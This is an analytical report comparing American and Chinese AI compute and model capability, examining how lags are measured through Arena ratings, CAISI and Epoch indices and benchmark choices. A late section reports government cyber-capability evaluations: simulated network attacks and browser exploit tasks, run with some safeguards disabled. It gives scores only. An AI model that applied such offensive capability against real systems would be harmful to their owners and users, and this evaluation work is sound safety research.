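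The paper's finding that China might catch up in output comes from other assumptions. One version, for instance, lets the efficiency of Chinese AI rise towards the American level while holding the American level fixed, so much of the catching up is assumed from the start. The paper also counts 5,381 data centres in the United States and about 449 in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. That comparison isn't much better, because it gives a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2.

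The 39 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the trade data, which show the United States receiving 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese figure covers other hardware. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national target of 300 exaflops by 2025 (one exaflop is a million trillion operations a second) for a programme that also includes supercomputing centres and large general-purpose data centres. The target is measured in 32-bit arithmetic, which leading AI models hardly use.

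The choice of number format can greatly change a measure of computing power. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, but it does not mention a format. An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion in 16-bit and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The official's figure could therefore equal 39 million H100s if it is in 32-bit, 2.6 million in 16-bit or 1.3 million in 8-bit. The 32-bit figure can't be right, because it is about twice the world total at the end of 2025. The 16-bit figure is close to the independent estimates and about half of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

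Counting planned capacity can also mislead. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis's count of about 24 gigawatts of working data centres in China and 56 in the United States. China is building or has announced about 50 gigawatts more. With those included, China appears to lead with 74 gigawatts, but only because the American figure excludes planned capacity. Finished data centres may also contain few AI chips. Shayne Heffernan, a financial commentator, estimates in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

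Chips can also stand idle. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticised Chinese industrial policy for allocating AI chips inefficiently among companies, and Beijing is building a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centres. If the network works, China could get more out of its chips without installing more.

### Money and electricity

The United States leads China in spending by about as much as it does in installed compute. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. That is about 7.5 times the $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Chinese spending is growing slightly faster, at over 80 per cent a year compared with 76 per cent for the American companies, but at those rates the ratio would still be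 above 7 two years later.

Private investment in AI looks far more lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. Company spending seems the better guide to compute, because the investment figure leaves out Chinese state funds and much of China's AI development takes place inside large companies that can pay for it from their other businesses. They may need that other income, as Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

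China's clear advantage is in electricity. Heffernan writes that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. This may come from figures like those given by NineTwoThree, a software agency, which lists 434 gigawatts of new wind and solar power in China and 53 gigawatts of new large-scale generation and storage in the United States, a ratio of 8.2. The agency warns that these are different categories. Wind and solar farms produce much less than their maximum on average, but even at a fifth of the maximum, China's new ones would supply 87 gigawatts, more than all of its existing and planned data centres could draw.

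Chinese builders are also quicker, typically finishing a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. In Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city where companies have committed to about 15 gigawatts of data centres, electricity costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing.

Cheap power saves little compared with the cost of building a data center such as Horinger. The chips there use 170 megawatts, or about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year if they run all the time. That much electricity costs around $80 million at Ulanqab's price and around $180 million at Beijing's. The saving is about $100 million a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build.

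Having enough power matters more than its price. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be short of about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028. If American companies had to leave chips in storage because they lacked the electricity to run them, China's advantage in electricity would start to narrow the gap in working compute. It is unclear how close they are to that point. Xataka describes electricity as the bottleneck in the West, while CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chips had become the tighter limit. China is short of chips, so it lacks the AI chips to use much of its spare electricity.

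### Training and serving

Developers use compute to train models and to run them for users (inference). Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so a model of any size has used as much compute for inference as for training once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 30 trillion.

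China passes that number every day. In July 2026 a spokesperson for its statistics bureau put national use at several hundred trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At 300 trillion, one day of use would take as much computing as ten such training runs if every token needed the full calculation. The real amount is lower because software can store its work on text it has already processed. Running models for users probably takes most of the compute, and the Chinese official who gave the national total expected it to account for 85 per cent by 2030.

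Training can also be delayed more easily than serving. A developer short of chips can train for longer, rent a foreign cluster for a few months, or save work by distilling a stronger model. These options don't help when millions of people want an answer within seconds. The developer then has to turn customers away, slow the service, raise prices or offer a smaller model. DeepSeek had this problem with the larger version of V4. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 new Huawei chips for serving and has no current plans to train on them.

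A developer short of computing power can partly make up for it by publishing its model's weights, because customers can then run the model on their own chips. The developer gains users it could not have served itself, but gives up much of the income it would need to buy more compute.

China's weak point in training is large clusters. Kyle Chan told Voice of America that limits on foreign compute would have a major impact on the big training runs behind flagship models. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

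Measuring computing power in H100 equivalents may understate the American lead in running models for users. Epoch AI has built an index of how many users a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that by this measure Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation, is worth eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips provide 73 per cent of the world's capacity for such work but only 50 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, and China cannot legally import them. However, the index does not account for software, and in a test with Moonshot's Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved only about half of what the index predicted.

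### Whether the ratio is widening

The American lead is growing, whether counted by location or by owner. The United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the share owned by Chinese companies fell.

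China's computing power is growing quickly. The official total rose by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, to about 2.5 times its previous level. The world's total grew to 2.6 times its previous level in the year to mid-2026, so even on Beijing's own figures China was roughly keeping pace, not catching up. A report by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur puts China's growth in 2026 at only 88 per cent.

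The ratio will probably widen further, because the American lead in new chips is larger than the lead in installed ones. Suppose the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10. If the United States adds 140 over the next year and China adds 10, the totals become 210 and 20, and the ratio rises from 7 to 10.5 even though China has doubled its compute. The actual imbalance in new chips may be greater than the 14 to 1 in this example. Institute for Progress researchers estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the number format.

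The trend by user is harder to determine. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.7 million H100s in April and the Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million in October come from different methods, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Renting has clearly helped China. Sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

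In October the Institute for Progress forecast that the compute available to China would reach 8.8 million H100s in 2027. Rentals would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million, accounting for more than 40 per cent of the increase. In November the United States began to require licences for large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. If the rule kept rentals at 1 million and nothing replaced the lost growth, China's total would reach 7 million, an increase of about half instead of the near doubling in the forecast.

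## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured

CAISI (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models when it came out in April 2026. DeepSeek's published test scores suggested a gap of about two months, and the company said three to six. That month, Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent and called the gap "effectively closed". Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, so the disagreement is mostly about how far. Much of it comes from who chose the tests and how they turned the scores into a gap.

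### Arena ratings and the 2.7 per cent

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A − B) ÷ 400))

Stanford HAI gives the best American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a rating of 1,464. Under the formula, that 39-point difference means the American model should win about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

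The 2.7 per cent lead, which is 39 divided by 1,464, is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating and still predict the same votes. The ratings would then be 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4 per cent. Stanford's chapter gives two percentages for the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, 3.3 per cent in the summary and 3.4 per cent in the main text. This is apparently because one calculation divides by the higher rating and the other by the lower.

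The win rate is a better guide. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means winning 85 comparisons in 100. Stanford is therefore right that the gap has become much smaller, although winning 56 in 100 is still a lead.

A small lead in votes can also hide a large lead on difficult work. Suppose 88 of 100 requests are so easy that the vote is a coin toss, and the American model wins all of the other 12. It then wins about 44 of the easy comparisons and 56 overall, the same as if it were slightly better at everything. Votes also reflect whatever voters like. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argue that companies can privately test several versions of a model before one appears in the ranking, and that extra data from Arena helps them do better on Arena-style tests.

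Percentages make more sense on a test where zero means no marks, but they still need care. The 3 per cent gap in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* comes from scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's on the LiveBench test. By the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's method comes from research on school exams. Item response theory was developed to work out both how able the students are and how hard the questions are from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

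chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The logistic function gives a model a 50 per cent chance of solving a task when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, and a chance close to 0 or 100 per cent when the two are far apart. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so nobody has to decide in advance which tasks are hard.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine tests in five domains. Each domain has equal weight, and so does each test within a domain. The last column shows the resulting weight of each of the nine tests. These weights are approximate because the full calculation covered 16 tests and 35 models.

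| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 20% |
| Mathematics | Three competitions (average) | 98% | 96% | 20% |

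CAISI has not released PortBench, a test it built in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it used a non-public version that only a few outsiders may have seen. V4 Pro trails by more than 30 points on both tests and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges for which CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. Together, these three tests carry half the weight. On the other tests, the two models are within 7 points of each other.

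The overall scores were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = 3^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

"Triple" is a rounded figure. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points, which would make the ratio 14. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points and the ratio between about 10 and 16.

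An odds ratio of 12 matters most on tasks that V4 Pro often fails. If V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 58 per cent chance. If V4 Pro's chance is 50 per cent, GPT-5.5's is about 93 per cent, and if V4 Pro's is 90 per cent, GPT-5.5's is 99 per cent. The ratio is lower than 12 on every test in the table, and about 5 on the hacking challenges, because each test includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither does, which bring the models' average scores closer together.

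CAISI measured the lag in months by looking for an older American model with results similar to those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores that models have obtained on many different tests, using an approach set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, and others from public rankings and the developers' reports. The current formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, resembles CAISI's but works with whole tests and adds a slope for each one:

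expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope describes how sharply a test separates models. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at telling apart models with capability near 145.4, but it barely separates much weaker models, which all score close to 0 per cent, or much stronger ones, which all score close to 100.

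Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. As with Arena, only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index was launched, a 5-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

Epoch AI gives V4 Pro 149.2 points and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, 158.7. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap can be turned into months:

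lag = 9.4 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 ≈ 8 months

This agrees with CAISI's result. Both organisations also place V4 Pro close to GPT-5 and to GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model from March 2026. The agreement is good evidence, though both calculations probably used some of the same public tests.

The margin of error is wide. Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges are 147.5 to 151.2 for V4 Pro and 156.4 to 161.5 for GPT-5.5. Treating the two as independent gives a lag of roughly 5 to 11 months. Scores also change when Epoch AI recalculates them with new data. DeepSeek's V3.2 went from 144.6 in Epoch AI's earlier comparison to 146.5 in the later data, a change equivalent to more than a month and a half, although the model was the same.

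The rate of 14 points a year can change too. The best score rose by only 6 points a year until models learned to reason at length before answering. At that rate, a gap of 9.4 points would be a lag of 19 months.

### Three ways to define a lag

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure the lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models reached Chinese models' current level, while the forward-looking lag is the time China will need to reach today's American level. Most published figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

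Even the backward lag has three common definitions, because two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can measure from the first American model above the Chinese one, from the last one below it, or from the date when a trend line through the best American models passed that level. The first choice tends to understate the lag and the second to overstate it. These are the results for V4 Pro with Epoch AI's scores:

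| Starting point | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| American model just above (GPT-5, 150.0) | August 2025 | 8.5 |
| American model just below (o3-pro, 147.5) | June 2025 | 10.4 |
| American trend line at 149.2 | July 2025 | 9.2 |

Scaling01 prefers trend lines because they depend less on when a company releases a model, but they can hide a real change in pace.

The choice of Chinese model can matter more than the definition. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 Pro came out. Kimi K2.6 has 151.0 points on Epoch AI's index. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which puts the lag at five months instead of eight and a half. That change comes from a difference of less than two points, well within the margin of error.

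Analysts can measure the forward lag directly once both countries have reached the same level. GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to do so, Z.ai's GLM-5.1, followed exactly eight months later. For American models that China has not yet matched, analysts have to extend the Chinese trend. In July 2026 scaling01 calculated a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, but estimated that China would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone who wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs the forward lag.

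A gap in points does not always convert neatly into a lag in months. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones, on average. At a rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. The 8-point gap and the four-month lag can both be right if the lag is measured from release dates, because a sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points without immediately adding to the backward lag.

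### Tests, budgets and dates

Two respected indices can give different gaps for the same model. By scaling01's calculation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on the ECI. Scaling01 says that 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, and prefers the ECI as a measure of general ability. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

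Developers also choose their tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, including 24 for vision or agent tasks and none for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The lag can also differ by subject within one evaluation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model overall but a four-month-old one in cyber tasks.

Developers can also train models towards public tests, which makes the scores less reliable. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is not. The wider gap on PortBench does not necessarily show that V4 Pro was trained towards the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both, with 73 and 41 per cent against 74 and 44. PortBench may be harder for weaker models, whoever makes them. American companies face the same suspicion. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused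 Meta in 2025 of tuning special versions of Llama 4 for rankings and perhaps training on test questions, which Meta disputed.

Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do on each task. CAISI set a limit of 1 million tokens for each hacking or PortBench task and 500,000 for each SWE-Bench Verified task, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a reduced weight. A model that needs long chains of reasoning may run out of tokens before it finishes. CAISI thinks its limits are one reason its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. A tight limit seems fair for estimating how many users a country short of chips can serve, but it is less suitable for judging what a determined attacker could do with one valuable target and plenty of time.

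Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

Nearly all estimates of the lag use release dates, because companies seldom say when they finished training. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Scaling01 suspects that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones before a release, and that this could add about a month to the real lag. This figure is a guess, because Chinese companies also hold models back for unknown periods.

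CAISI's May comparison covered only publicly released models, but its July comparison included Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Including such a model raises the American level that China has to reach, but does not affect the backward lag until a Chinese model comes close to it. For its July capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores show what the models can do, which may be more than the public can get them to do.

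### An American agency grading Chinese models

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also described CAISI as a key part of the effort to advance American AI leadership. CAISI might therefore not be free to announce that China had caught up.

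CAISI replies that it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not pick them by their results. That answers the charge that it dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, and mathematics competitions, where the models are almost level, make up a fifth of the weight. But an agency can also favour one side by choosing subjects in which that side is known to be strong, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. The set has changed over time too. The July results no longer include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly, but they add a test of how well models write software attacks, on which American models are far ahead.

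The agreement with Epoch AI is more reassuring than the promise, because Epoch AI is not a government body and chooses its own tests. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low results. And it reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, which favours DeepSeek. Political bias could still have influenced the choice of subjects, but it probably does not account for much of the eight-month gap.

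Joint testing with other governments could also help. CAISI, the American agency, worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But Britain is an ally, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single test with 41 tasks, so its margin of error was wider than the other models'.

### Scores for whole countries

Some researchers rate countries instead of models. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4, summed across seven categories that include research, industry, talent and social impact. Technical performance is worth only 15 of the 100 points, and the United States leads there by 12.9 to 10.0.

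The result depends heavily on the weights. Policy and governance is worth 10 points, and the United States leads by 8.9 to 5.3, partly because American legislation on AI has risen sharply, though the Trump administration tends to regard such legislation as a handicap. Social impact, which covers how widely people use AI, is also worth 10 points, and China leads by 7.0 to 4.1. Moving the 10 points for policy to social impact would shrink the overall American lead from 8.7 points to 2.2.

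## Whether the lead in models is shrinking

The American lead in models shrank greatly between 2023 and January 2025 and has fluctuated since. Chinese models came close to the American frontier in January 2025, fell back over the rest of that year, came close again in the summer of 2026 and fell back in November. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American.

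### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers were far behind while GPT-4 led. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023.

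DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 cut the American lead to about 3 points. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The first American model of that type, OpenAI's o1-preview, had come out only 4.3 months earlier.

| | Chinese model | ECI | Best American model | ECI | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139 | o1 | 142 | 3 | 4.3 |
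| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 158 | Claude Fable 5 | 163 | 5 | 4.4 |

The whole numbers come from SCSP. The decimals come from Epoch AI, using its older data for November 2025 and its newer data for April 2026. The lag runs from the release of the first American model with a higher score, except that R1's lag runs from the release of o1-preview. For Kimi K3, that model is GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released in March 2026 and scores 158.6 in Epoch AI's data.

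K3 was a little over four months behind the frontier, about the same as R1 had been. But that lag meant a larger gap in scores, about 5 points for K3 compared with about 3 for R1, because the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, according to Epoch AI.

Whether the gap is growing or shrinking depends on the starting date. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 19 points and the best American one by 21, so the gap widened slightly. Measured from November 2025, the gap narrowed, because the Chinese score rose by 13 points and the American one by 9. The starting date can matter even within a single month. Kimi K2 Thinking was 5 points behind when Moonshot AI released it on 6 November 2025, and 9 points behind when Google released Gemini 3 Pro 12 days later.

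CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking that month and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi solved 40 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking test, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5. It narrowly beat GPT-5 in one mathematics competition.

*How far behind are open models?* uses a different method and finds much the same history. For each of 17 tests, it sets a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models makes almost no difference after mid-2024. By the spring of 2026 the gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

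Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* credits this analysis to Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who thinks Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Part of the difference may come from how the models are tested. Testers who keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on another company's servers so that the developer never sees the questions, and models can perform slightly worse on those servers.

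The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted in May that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the US and China widening, while Artificial Analysis's chart showed it holding roughly constant.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models revived talk of China catching up in the summer of 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, about level with a Western model from February. CAISI tested it and estimated that it was six months behind. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark.

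The gap also depended on the length of the task. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 points and Opus 4.8 scored 85 in a test of work at a computer's command line. In a test of long programming projects, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus 4.8 scored 26.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported that Arena ranked it first for building web interfaces and that Vals AI, another testing firm, ranked it second overall, behind Claude Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

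Fedasiuk has a point about the six to eight months, since K3's lag on the ECI was shorter. But "caught up" is an overstatement. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports scores for web interfaces of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, so K3 should win about 57 of 100 comparisons between them. However, K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and was far behind the best American models.

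Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the best American models and guessed six. He considered it good but unsurprising, since its preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He attributed many of its gains to size. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for the largest earlier Chinese models, and he expected that Moonshot would not be able to make another such jump for a while.

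K3 may still matter more than R1 did, although both were about four months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while K3 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, can do much of the programming and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue soar. A customer whose work needs a certain level of ability may not mind that a better model exists once one has reached that level. The paper also argues that every test belongs to a particular era and that one fixed set of tests cannot measure the gap over several years.

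### 3 per cent in October, 18 points in November

New American models soon pushed K3 down the rankings. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September. Yet on 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence said that the American lead had fallen to a record low of 3 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) explains that this figure was the gap on LiveBench between DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model. The lead on the same measure had been 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June.

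In November Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47, or 28 per cent lower.

Much of the difference between the two readings comes from what happened between them. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, after giving K3 a lot of additional training. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model on this index went from 12 points to 3 and then to 18 in little more than a month.

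K3.1 Pro's score also fell from 55 to 47, though the model itself hadn't changed, because Artificial Analysis changed its method. If Opus 5.5 lost 8 points too, it would now score 50, and newer American models would account for 15 of the 18 points. The real share is probably a bit smaller, since the new tests lowered the scores of Chinese models slightly more than those of American ones.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. At the time of the Bloomberg report, the best open-weight model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench but about 21 per cent behind on Artificial Analysis's index (12 points out of 58). LiveBench has less room to separate the leading models, since they all score above 80. A large part of Artificial Analysis's index consists of agent tasks, where a model has to get many steps right in a row, so small differences in accuracy compound. If one model gets each step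 right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent, the first will complete a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time and the second 22 per cent.

Both readings can be right, since China was nearly level on fairly short questions in early October and well behind on a broader, harder set of tests in November. Neither number describes the whole field, and even on LiveBench only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The harder tests seem more relevant to a national-security goal because they are closer to the work a government would want an agent to do alone.

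Developers can also fix a model's weakness quickly. K3 scored 13 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working at the command line. Three months later K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent, just below Opus 5.5 (66.4) and above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2).

### Whether the gap in cyber skills is larger

The best public comparison of hacking ability comes from UK AISI and CAISI, which tested Kimi K3 in July. One of their tests, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

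The other test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each built around a real flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the flaw into a working attack and earns points for partial progress. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The highest-scoring result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. With no successes in 41 tries, K3's true success rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, but the difference between K3 and those models is far too big to be chance.

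These were preliminary results from a few tests, and the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it included a deliberate path for the attack. As in CAISI's other July tests, the American models ran with some safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Measured in months, though, the cyber lag is not clearly longer than the general one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a longer test with many steps, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with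 Opus 4.6 on that test until step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in cyber tasks than overall.

The apparent contradiction comes from a leap on the American side. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. A backward-looking measure of the lag misses such a leap at first, but a comparison of current scores shows it, with K3 at 0 out of 41 and the leaders at 20. American defenders and intelligence agencies would care more about current scores while the gap lasts.

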